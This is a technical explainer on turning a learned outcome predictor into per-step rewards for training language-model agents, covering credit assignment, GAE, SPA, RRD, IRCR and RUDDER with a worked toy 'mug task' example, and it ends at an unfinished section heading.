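# Turning a Learned Predictor of the Final Score into Step-by-Step Rewards for AI Agents

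## Why one score at the end is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, the result is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since about 2024, developers have used it to train AI agents, which are large language models that work on a task over many rounds by calling tools, reading web pages, editing files or giving commands in a simulated household. Such a run is often easy to grade only at the end, for example by checking whether the tests pass or whether the right product is in the basket. The training algorithm therefore receives one number for a run that may contain dozens of decisions.

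One remedy, called reward redistribution, is to train the agent on a contribution for each step instead of a single final score. Developers first train a second model, an outcome predictor, on finished runs to predict the final score. A conversion rule then turns its predictions into a positive or negative contribution for each step. Usually the contributions must add up to the run's final score, which is called the sum condition.

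### Runs, steps and scores

An agent acts according to a policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives each possible action a probability based on what has happened so far. The policy's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, which for a language model are its weights. A run begins with an instruction $x$. At step $t$ the agent produces an action $a_t$, including any reasoning it writes beforehand, and the environment (such as a shell, a website or a simulated kitchen) returns an observation $o_t$. The full record is the trajectory $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$. The prefix $h_t$ is the part of the trajectory up to and including step $t$, and $h_0$ is the instruction alone. The terminal score $R(\tau)$, usually between 0 and 1, measures how fully the agent completed the task.

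Textbook treatments such as OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, attach policies and values to states, meaning complete descriptions of the world. A language-model agent has only its own record to go on, so the prefix takes the place of the state. The textbooks also allow a reward $r_t$ at every step and define the return as their sum,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t ,$$

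where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. When the only reward is the terminal score and $\gamma = 1$, the return is simply $R(\tau)$.

The mug task is an invented example with three steps, small enough to calculate by hand. The agent has to fetch a particular mug and make sure it is clean. That mug is dirty and in the cupboard, and the drawer holds a different one. At step 1, the agent opens either the cupboard or the drawer and takes out the mug inside. At step 2, it looks around the kitchen, which changes nothing. At step 3, it either washes the mug or doesn't. At steps 1 and 3, the policy chooses each option with probability one half. The final score is 1 if the agent opens the cupboard and washes the mug, and 0 otherwise, so one run in four succeeds on average.

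### Value and advantage

The value of a prefix is the average terminal score to expect from there if the agent continues with its present policy. The action value is the same average once the next action is fixed, and the advantage is the difference between them:

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid h_t], \qquad Q(h_{t-1}, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid h_{t-1}, a_t],$$

$$A(h_{t-1}, a_t) = Q(h_{t-1}, a_t) - V(h_{t-1}).$$

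A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average action at that point.

The values in the mug task are easiest to compute backwards from the end. The value is 1 after the agent washes the right mug and 0 after it skips washing. After the cupboard and the idle step, these two endings are equally likely, so the value is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.5$. The value is also 0.5 directly after the cupboard, because the idle step always follows and changes nothing. After the drawer, the value is 0 because no later action can make the run succeed. The value at the start is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.25$.

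Opening the cupboard therefore has an advantage of $0.5 - 0.25 = +0.25$, and opening the drawer has an advantage of $-0.25$. The idle step has an advantage of 0. Washing the right mug has an advantage of $+0.5$ and skipping the wash has one of $-0.5$, but after the drawer both have an advantage of 0. These advantages depend on the agent's current policy as well as the task. If the agent always washed, the advantage of opening the cupboard would rise to $+0.5$ and the advantage of washing would fall to 0, because washing would no longer be better than what the agent does on average.

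### One score for every step

A training algorithm is given trajectories and their scores, not these advantages, and must infer which actions made the difference. This difficulty is called the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces the name to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and attributes the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

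Policy gradient methods take on the problem in the bluntest way. They shift $\theta$ a little in the direction that raises the average terminal score $J(\theta)$ fastest, and that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\, \Psi_t\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in the parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely after $h_{t-1}$. The weight $\Psi_t$ scales this change, and a negative weight reverses it. OpenAI's *Part 3* derives the simplest form, in which the weight at every step is the whole return $R(\tau)$. The derivation starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$.

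Subtracting a baseline (a number that does not depend on the action taken) from the weight leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The probabilities of all the actions at a given point add up to one, so the baseline's contributions to the gradient cancel on average. The advantage is also a valid weight. The gradient estimate has the same expected value under all these choices, but how much it varies between runs depends on the choice.

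That scatter is visible in the mug task. Take the average score, 0.25, as the baseline and give every step the same weight, the run's score minus 0.25:

| Run | Score | Weight on every step | Advantage, step 1 | Advantage, step 2 | Advantage, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard, idle, wash | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| cupboard, idle, skip | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| drawer, idle, wash | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
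| drawer, idle, skip | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the successful run, the idle step gets the same weight as the washing. When the agent opens the cupboard but then skips washing, the update makes the correct first action less likely. These errors cancel over many runs, because opening the cupboard gets $+0.75$ half the time and $-0.25$ the other half, which averages to its true advantage of $+0.25$. The uniform weight is therefore correct in expectation, but the average takes many runs to converge.

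The number of runs needed depends on the policy's parameters. Suppose one number controls the first choice through the logistic function, so that at even odds the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for the cupboard and $-0.5$ for the drawer. The true gradient is 0.125. With uniform weights, each run gives an estimate of 0.375, −0.125, 0.125 or 0.125, and it takes about 200 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient. With the exact advantages as weights, every run gives the true gradient, 0.125.

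Idle steps make learning harder as runs get longer. In the mug task, the agent has only one possible action at step 2, so an undeserved reward there can't change any probability. A real agent chooses its idle steps from among alternatives. If it chooses between two equally useless options and a separate parameter controls that choice, each run pushes the parameter up or down even though neither option affects the score. With 50 such choices in a run, the noise they add to that run's gradient is typically almost nine times as large as the true gradient.

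### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training agents, works in rounds. It collects runs with the current policy, estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each action, and then makes several passes of updates over the same data. The repeated passes save runs but carry a risk, because after the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the damage with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$, the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and maximize

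$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\big],$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If the estimated advantage of the cupboard is positive, the objective rewards raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and no further in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39. Clipping controls the size of the update. It does nothing to correct a wrong $\hat A_t$.

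The usual source of $\hat A_t$ is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper. It relies on a learned estimate of the value, which will also be written $V$, and on the residuals

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1}),$$

each of which measures how far the outlook changed over one step. At the last step the residual is $R(\tau) - V(h_{T-1})$. The value after that step is already the score itself, and adding both would count it twice. GAE then sums the present and later residuals with shrinking weights:

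$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimate gives to later residuals. In the run with the cupboard, the idle step and no washing, the residuals are $+0.25$, 0 and $-0.5$ if the values are exact. With $\lambda = 0$, the first action gets $+0.25$, its true advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets the sum of the residuals, $-0.25$, which is the final score minus the value at the start, so it is blamed for a later mistake, as it is under uniform weights. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimate is still about $-0.20$.

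Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would be the right choice if the values were exact, but the value estimate has to be learned from the same delayed scores. Suppose that early in training it is 0.25 at every prefix. Then the first residual is zero whichever door the agent opens, and with $\lambda = 0$ the policy learns nothing about the first choice. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the policy gradient estimate is right on average however bad $V$ is, but it is noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more data will not remove it and training may settle on a poor policy.

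Learning the values is itself slow when the reward comes late. Monte Carlo learning fits each value to the final scores of the runs that passed through that point, so it has to average over everything that might happen afterwards. Temporal-difference learning instead moves each value towards the next one, so information about the score travels backwards one step at a time. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay.

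A long run also weakens the signal through the factor $\gamma\lambda$. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPA-RL*, which introduces the redistribution method Stepwise Progress Attribution, that under a single terminal reward nearly all residuals except the last are close to zero, so step $t$ receives the final residual multiplied by roughly $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$. For $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a run of 50 steps, about 8 percent of the final residual reaches the first action. This argument applies when the value estimate cannot yet distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. With accurate values, a first action that changed the expected score would produce its own residual at step 1, and distance from the end would matter much less.

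### The same problem at full scale

Real runs are far longer than the mug task. Agent runs typically last 10 to more than 100 rounds and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. If one wrong tool call in the third round makes the run fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

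Many developers still give every step the same weight. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent attempts the same instruction several times, and the algorithm applies each trajectory's advantage to every token in it. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, reports the same practice for Cursor's commercial coding agent, on tasks that take hundreds of actions. Equal weighting works fairly well. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, by Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), a language model with seven billion parameters solved 15 percent of the household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark before training and 83 percent after training with GRPO, which gives every step of a run the same weight. Methods that grade steps separately reached 92 to 96 percent.

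The pattern from the table remains, and Huo and colleagues describe it as two failures: training reinforces redundant actions in successful trajectories and suppresses useful ones in failed trajectories. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a conversation with Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the procedure "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long stretch of work yields one number, which the algorithm then spreads over the whole trajectory. Cursor reached a similar view with its later model Composer 2.5, calling the final reward "a noisy signal for where it went wrong".

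Comparing steps directly does not by itself remove the noise. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep* that the score following a step also depends on later actions, the environment's responses and the length of the run. In the mug task, half of all runs that open the cupboard still end with a score of 0.

Converting an outcome predictor's output into step contributions is meant to put the reward at the step that changed how the run was likely to end, so that the agent gets credit for opening the cupboard and none for the idle step. The sum condition keeps each run's total equal to its terminal score, so that an agent that collects more reward also completes more of its tasks.

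## Fitting step contributions that add up to the score

The most direct way to obtain such contributions is to train a network on their sum. The network, or scorer, assigns a number $\hat c_t$ to every step of a finished run. The sum of these numbers serves as a prediction of the terminal score, and training adjusts the scorer's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t\Big)^2\Big].$$

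The final score is the only label, so nobody has to grade individual steps. The scorer predicts that score as a sum of step contributions, so no separate rule is needed to convert the prediction into step rewards. The contributions add up to the actual score only as closely as the scorer fits the data, because nothing in the formula forces them to match.

### How SPA trains its scorer

Wang and colleagues' method, Stepwise Progress Attribution (SPA), applies this loss to language-model agents in a simulated web shop (WebShop) and two simulated households (ALFWorld and VirtualHome). They first fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open language model with three billion parameters, to imitate successful expert runs for three epochs (passes over the data). Each expert action comes with a short written thought, and the model learns to produce both. The environment's replies stay in the text as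 context, but the model does not learn to produce them. This stage matters for the scorer as well as the agent, because the scores would carry almost no information about which steps help if nearly every run ended with a score of 0.

The resulting agent then attempts every training task ten times, without demonstrations, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the agent chooses each word, and at 0.7 its attempts at the same task differ. Wang and colleagues want this variety because they need to observe an action after many different histories to estimate what it contributes. ALFWorld has 2,851 training tasks, which makes 28,510 runs, each with its own score. Runs on this benchmark average eight steps, so the scorer has to divide those scores among roughly 228,000 steps.

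The scorer is a Llama-3.2-3B model with a small multilayer perceptron attached to its last hidden layer. For each step, the language model converts the text of the run so far into a vector, and the perceptron reduces the vector to a single number. The text contains the instruction, all earlier actions and replies, and the current thought and action. It excludes the environment's reply to that action, $o_t$, so the input at step $t$ is $(h_{t-1}, a_t)$.

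Because of this cut-off, the scorer rates an agent's search of the web shop before the results appear, so good or bad results can change only the contributions of later steps. The reply to the last action affects no contribution. If chance in that reply decides the outcome, runs that give the scorer identical inputs can end with different scores, and the closest possible fit is the average of those scores.

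Wang and colleagues train the scorer for one epoch on all the exploration runs, with a batch size of eight and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. They then use it to compute the contributions for those same runs. Because the scorer was trained on these runs, a close match between sums and scores is weaker evidence than a match on new runs would be, although training for a single pass limits how much it can memorize individual runs. They argue in an appendix that replacing the terminal score with the contributions leaves the policy gradient unchanged. They acknowledge that the scorer needs tuning for each domain and that it may be less accurate in runs of thousands of steps, which they did not test.

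### Least squares on the scores of whole runs

The loss predates language-model agents. Zhang places SPA in the line of work that began with RUDDER, which also divides a predicted score among steps. The loss formula is closer to the least-squares estimator that Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) derived in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* for settings where rating every action is impractical. In one of their examples, a person can rate a self-driving car's whole drive more easily than each decision in it.

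They assume a finite number of states and actions. Each pair of a state and an action has its own hidden reward, and the agent learns only the total for the run. Let $d_k$ be the list of how often each pair occurred in run $k$, and $R_k$ the run's score. Apart from noise, the score is then the product of the counts and the unknown rewards, $R_k = d_k^\top r$, which is an ordinary linear regression. Its solution has a closed form,

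$$\hat r = \Big(\sum_k d_k d_k^\top + \eta I\Big)^{-1} \sum_k d_k R_k ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is a small positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible.

Efroni and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between $\hat r$ and the true rewards, where the distance weights each combination of pairs by how much information the recorded runs provide about it. The estimate is therefore reliable for pairs that occur alongside different pairs in different runs, but may stay poor for pairs that always occur together. For example, the idle step in the mug task occurs exactly once in every run, so the scores are not enough to separate its contribution from a constant added to the other steps.

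Later methods replace the table of rewards with a neural network that takes the current state and action as input, and minimize the squared gap by gradient descent. SPA uses the same loss but gives the network the full text of the run so far instead of the current state.

The guarantee of Efroni and colleagues assumes that the score is a sum of separate rewards. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, name cases where this is plausible, such as the distance a robot runs, the time a route takes or the number of products made in an hour. An additive model can also find decisive moments. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), a model estimated how much each past state contributes to a later reward, and its estimates spiked at the states that follow critical actions. An agent that used these estimates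 solved the Atari game Skiing, where the reward comes very late, 25 times faster than the best published result.

The score in the mug task does not have this additive form. Success requires the right mug and the washing together, so the score behaves like a product. Suppose that the scorer's only input is the current action. It then has five numbers to choose, one each for the cupboard, the drawer, the idle step, washing and skipping. With the four runs equally frequent, the least-squares fit follows from averages. The average score is 0.25 overall, 0.5 after the cupboard and 0 after the drawer, a deviation of 0.25 up or down. Washing and skipping have the same two averages. The prediction for each run is the overall average plus its two deviations:

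- cupboard, idle, wash: $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$, and the score is 1
- cupboard, idle, skip: $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.25$, and the score is 0
- drawer, idle, wash: $0.25 - 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.25$, and the score is 0
- drawer, idle, skip: $0.25 - 0.25 - 0.25 = -0.25$, and the score is 0

Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625 and the sum condition fails in all four runs. More data or a larger network would not help, because the scorer assigns each action a single number. To match the scores, washing would have to be worth one point more than skipping after the cupboard, but the same as skipping after the drawer. The fitted difference is 0.5 in both cases, so the scorer rewards the agent for washing the wrong mug.

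The compromise also depends on which agent produced the runs. If the agent washed the mug nine times out of ten, the best fit would predict 0.95, 0.45, 0.05 and −0.45 for the same four runs. The mean squared error would fall to 0.0225, but the run that takes the right mug and leaves it dirty would now get a total of 0.45 despite failing. That run is rare in this data, so the average loss can be low even though the run's total is badly wrong.

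### Averages and random samples of steps

Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), a simpler method, does without the regression. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) introduced it in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. It rescales the scores of past runs to lie between 0 and 1, then gives each state-action pair the average score of all the runs that contain it. Each run's score is spread uniformly over its steps, so the averages differ only because good actions occur more often in better runs. In a 50-by-50 grid with a score only at the end of each run, the averages came to favour moves towards the goal along the diagonal between start and goal. They remained imprecise in the far corners, which the agent did not need to visit.

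IRCR needs no extra network, but its contributions do not satisfy the sum condition. In the mug task, averaging per action gives the cupboard step 0.5, the idle step 0.25 and the washing step 0.5, so the steps of the successful run add up to 1.25. Averaging also requires steps that recur. Exact repeats are rare in continuous robot control, so Gangwani and colleagues label each step with the score of its own run and rely on the agent's value network to average over similar steps. A language-model agent rarely repeats an exact history either. Without a network to generalize between similar histories, IRCR would give every step the score of its run, which is the uniform weighting that reward redistribution was meant to replace.

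Ren and colleagues connect IRCR with the least-squares fit. They start from a practical difficulty: to compute the loss for one run, the scorer has to process all $T$ steps, and their robot tasks last up to 1,000. Their method, randomized return decomposition (RRD), draws a random set $\mathcal{I}$ of $K$ steps and scales up the partial sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{I}}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \hat c_t\Big)^2\Big].$$

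The factor $T/K$ makes the scaled sum equal the full sum on average over the random draws. Its square still contains the noise of the draw, because the expected squared error of a noisy estimate is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. For $K$ steps drawn without repetition, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_K(\phi) = \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[T^2\, \mathrm{Var}_t(\hat c_t) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big],$$

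where $\mathrm{Var}_t(\hat c_t)$ is the variance of the contributions within one run. The first term measures how well the contributions fit the score. The second is a penalty on contributions that differ from step to step, and its weight shrinks as $K$ grows.

When $K = T$, the sample contains every step, so the penalty vanishes and RRD becomes the plain least-squares fit. When $K = 1$, RRD fits $T$ times the scorer's output for a single step to the whole score. If all runs have the same length and the network is flexible enough, the best output for a step is then the average score of the runs containing it, divided by $T$. This is the same as IRCR up to a constant factor.

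The mug task has three steps, so $K$ can be 1, 2 or 3. For a scorer whose input is the current action, the contributions add up as follows:

| Run | Score | Sum, K = 1 | Sum, K = 2 | Sum, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard, idle, wash | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| cupboard, idle, skip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| drawer, idle, wash | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| drawer, idle, skip | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
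| Mean squared error | | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.0625 |

The penalty pulls the sums towards the overall average and the contributions towards each other. The cupboard's contribution exceeds the drawer's by 0.5 at $K = 3$, 0.33 at $K = 2$ and 0.17 at $K = 1$.

In return, the penalty narrows the choice among solutions. Ren and colleagues call the plain fit ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps, and some solutions with a low loss are useless for guiding the agent. Their experiments on simulated walking and running robots support the penalty. A version of RRD that removes it by subtracting an estimate of the variance learned more slowly in most environments and ended with worse policies. With $K = 64$ in runs of up to 1,000 steps, the penalty has a weight of about 0.015. Among values of $K$ from 1 to 128, larger samples, which weaken the penalty, generally did better, although going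 beyond 64 brought a clear gain only in HalfCheetah, the task with the longest runs.

A preference for even contributions may work unusually well on these robots. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) measured how strongly the true rewards of neighbouring steps correlate in eleven simulated control tasks. The correlation was 0.88 or higher in four of them, including the Hopper and Walker2d robots, and close to 0 in Reacher and Pusher, which involve reaching for or pushing an object. A running robot covers a similar distance at each step, so even contributions are close to the true rewards. When one step is decisive, such as opening the right cupboard, the same preference shifts credit from that step to the routine steps around it.

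RRD's saving in computation also matters less for SPA. A language model like Llama can produce the vectors for all the steps of a run in one pass over its text, so leaving steps out of the sum would save little computation.

### Giving the scorer the history

The misfit in the mug task disappears when the scorer's input includes the earlier steps, because the scorer can then assign different contributions to washing after the cupboard and washing after the drawer. For example, it can assign 0.5 to the cupboard and 0 to both the drawer and the idle step. After the cupboard, washing gets 0.5 and skipping gets −0.5, and after the drawer both get 0. The sums are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0. Other divisions fit equally well, including one that puts the entire score on the last step. SPA's scorer receives the earlier steps it needs, since the text at step 3 shows which mug the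 agent took at step 1.

Some researchers object to scoring each step in isolation. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where people rate whole runs, and adds a hidden state to the reward model so that a step's score can depend on earlier steps. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also drops the assumption that a delayed reward is a sum of step rewards that ignore history.

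Xiao and Jiao make a related objection but change the loss instead of the input. Their network outputs a mean contribution and a standard deviation for each step. For each step, they subtract sampled contributions of all the other steps from the score and measure how probable the remainder is under a normal distribution with that step's mean and standard deviation. The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the remaining error, so steps with noisy contributions count for less in the fit. The squared-gap loss is the special case in which every standard deviation is 1 and the other steps' contributions have no noise. Their loss would not fix the misfit in the mug task, because the mean for washing would still be the same whichever mug the agent held. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, a later version by Xiao and Yu, explicitly models the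 dependence between steps with a function that measures how similar two steps are.

The input can also be narrower than the full state. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write code that turns each state and action into a few meaningful quantities, such as cost or efficiency. A small network, trained with the same squared-gap loss, converts these quantities into contributions. They argue that fitting the final score alone may not be enough to divide it well among the steps, and that prior knowledge about the task has to supply what is missing. On some tasks, their agents did better than agents trained on the environment's true step rewards. This approach helps when much of the full state is irrelevant, but in the mug task, one of the quantities would still have to record which mug the agent holds.

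Another variant assigns numbers to stretches of a run instead of single steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cuts each run at a random point and trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, so that its numbers for the two parts add up to the score. A step's contribution is the number for the stretch from the start through that step, minus the number for the stretch that ends just before it. When these differences are added over a whole run, the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving the number for the complete run, which training has fitted to the score.

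Scoring the second part on its own brings back a form of the earlier problem. If the record of that part does not show which mug the agent holds, "idle, wash" would have to be worth 1 after the cupboard and 0 after the drawer. In the robot tasks that Lin and colleagues use, the recorded state includes this kind of information. Standard algorithms are designed for a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so Lin and colleagues also train a second network to predict the differences from those two inputs. Its predictions average over the histories that led to that state and action. The contributions then add up to the score on average over runs, but no longer in each run.

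## Predicting the score after every step and taking differences

The subtraction in Lin and colleagues' method also works with a simpler kind of predictor. An outcome predictor $g$ can estimate the terminal score from the instruction alone and then again after every step. The contribution of a step is the change in the estimate:

$$\hat c_t = g(h_t) - g(h_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t = g(h_T) - g(h_0).$$

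When the contributions are summed, the intermediate predictions cancel, as in Lin and colleagues' method, leaving the last prediction minus the first. If the last prediction equals the terminal score, the contributions add up to that score minus $g(h_0)$, the score expected before the agent acts. This starting amount is the same for all runs of one instruction. A method can keep it as a separate entry or add it to the first step.

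In the mug task, the exact predictions are the values calculated earlier:

| Run | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard, idle, wash | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25, 0, +0.5 |
| cupboard, idle, skip | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25, 0, −0.5 |
| drawer, idle, wash | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25, 0, 0 |
| drawer, idle, skip | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25, 0, 0 |

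In the successful run, the starting 0.25 and the contributions of +0.25, 0 and +0.5 add up to 1. When the agent takes the right mug but fails to wash it, the contributions are +0.25, 0 and −0.5, and the total, including the starting 0.25, is 0. The agent still gets credit for opening the cupboard, and the step that caused the failure gets the negative contribution. If the agent washes the wrong mug, it gets no credit for that step.

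These contributions equal the true advantages because nothing in the mug task's environment is random. In general, the difference in value has two parts:

$$V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1}) = A(h_{t-1}, a_t) + \big[V(h_t) - Q(h_{t-1}, a_t)\big].$$

The part in brackets measures how much better or worse the environment's reply was than expected. For example, a web search gets a higher reward when the site happens to return a good page than when it returns an error. This difference averages to zero over many runs, so it adds noise to the agent's training but no bias.

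### The theorem behind RUDDER

RUDDER is based on a theorem about such differences. Arjona-Medina and colleagues measure the delay in a reward scheme by the total reward the agent can still expect after its current action. If the only reward is the terminal score, all of the expected reward lies in the future until the last step. They call a redistribution of reward optimal if it makes the expected future reward zero after every action.

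They prove that, for a given policy, a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is the difference between consecutive action values. Written with prefixes, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat c_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t\big] = Q(h_{t-1}, a_t) - Q(h_{t-2}, a_{t-1}).$$

The method sets the previous action value to 0 for the first step, so the starting amount goes to that step. In the mug task, opening the cupboard then earns 0.5 instead of 0.25, opening the drawer earns 0, and the rewards in the successful run add up to 1.

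One direction of the proof uses the telescoping sum. If every reward is a difference of action values, the rewards after a given action add up to the last action value minus the present one. The present action value is by definition the average score that follows, so this difference is zero on average. For the other direction, suppose that the later rewards have an expected sum of zero after every action. The rewards so far must then add up to the expected score, and subtracting this equation for one step from the equation for the next shows that each reward is a difference of action values.

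With an optimal redistribution, the algorithm can evaluate an action by averaging its immediate rewards instead of estimating its distant consequences. After the agent has opened the cupboard, for example, the idle step earns 0 and the last step earns +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The expected future reward is zero, so the algorithm can judge the choice of door by its immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also show that an action's average immediate reward equals its original action value minus an amount that is the same for all actions in that state, so the advantages are unchanged.

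The difference between consecutive action values credits the environment's luck to a different step than the prefix version above. An action value does not yet include the reply to the action, so a lucky reply raises the contribution of the next step instead of the one that triggered it. The agent has seen the reply by then, and the luck adds the same amount to the contribution of every action it could choose next, so it acts like a baseline. Both versions give the correct policy gradient on average if the values are exact.

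The theorem holds for one policy at a time. As the agent improves, the correct differences change along with the advantages, but a predictor trained on older runs still produces the old ones. RUDDER therefore retrains its predictor while the agent learns. The optimal reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot, in general, make the expected future reward zero.

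### How RUDDER trains its predictor

No one knows the action values in advance, so RUDDER estimates them by regression on finished episodes (complete runs of a game or task). The input is the sequence of states and actions, and the target is the episode's total reward. The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells that carry information from one step to the next. It predicts the total reward at every step, and the differences between consecutive predictions become the rewards. If the last prediction differs from the actual total reward, RUDDER adds the remainder as a separate correction.

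The training loss puts most weight on the end of the sequence. In the Atari video game experiments, the squared error of the last prediction has weight 1, and the average squared error over all steps has weight 0.1. Two more terms, also with weight 0.1, train the network to predict its own output ten steps ahead and quantities such as the reward over the next 10 or 50 frames. The three terms with weight 0.1 encourage the network to register an important event as soon as it happens.

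The emphasis on the end came from a failed attempt by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who had begun the project four years earlier by using an LSTM as an ordinary value function. This did not work because scores vary too much when predicted from the beginning of a run. Late in a run, less is uncertain and the prediction error is more informative. To reduce that error, the network has to store the events that decided the outcome, and its prediction changes at the step where it stores them. In one test, RUDDER had already solved the task when the network's errors were still too large for learning from it as a value function. The differences between successive predictions can thus point to the right step before the predictions are accurate.

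Taking differences makes the method sensitive to errors that change from step to step. If the prediction after the idle step in the mug task is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the idle step earns +0.1 and washing earns only +0.4. An error that is the same before and after a step does not affect that step's contribution, so it helps if the predictor's errors are similar at neighbouring prefixes.

The main argument for using an LSTM rather than a feedforward network is that its errors tend to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. Consecutive LSTM predictions come from nearly the same memory contents, so their errors tend to be similar, whereas a feedforward network has no memory and has to predict the score afresh from each state and action. By default the LSTM stores nothing new at a step, and its prediction stays the same. Suppose the predictions have a typical error of 0.05. An idle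 step then receives a false reward of about 0.07 if the errors at neighbouring steps are independent, but only about 0.007 if their correlation is 0.99.

Rare successes also make the predictor harder to train. If one run in a thousand succeeds, a predictor that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001. RUDDER therefore keeps a "lessons buffer" of up to 128 stretches of play. It ranks them by prediction error and by how far their return is from the buffer's average, with equal weight on each. A new stretch replaces the lowest-ranked one if it ranks higher. Training starts once the buffer holds at least 32 stretches and the network has seen different returns, and it samples stretches with large errors more often.

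Oversampling unusual runs means the predictions no longer match the average score under the agent's policy. If half of the training runs in the mug task are successes instead of a quarter, the best predictions are 0.5 at the start and 0.75 after the cupboard. The final step then earns +0.25 for washing and −0.75 for skipping. The rewards for the two actions still differ by 1, but the agent's average reward at that step is −0.25, so the redistribution is no longer optimal.

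RUDDER also limits the damage a poor predictor can do. On Atari, the PPO update uses a weighted average of two advantages, one from the original reward and one from the redistributed reward. With returns scaled between −10 and 10, the redistributed-reward advantage gets full weight when the last prediction is exact and none when that prediction is off by 2 or more. This check covers only the last prediction, so it cannot detect an error that moves credit between earlier steps.

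### Explaining away

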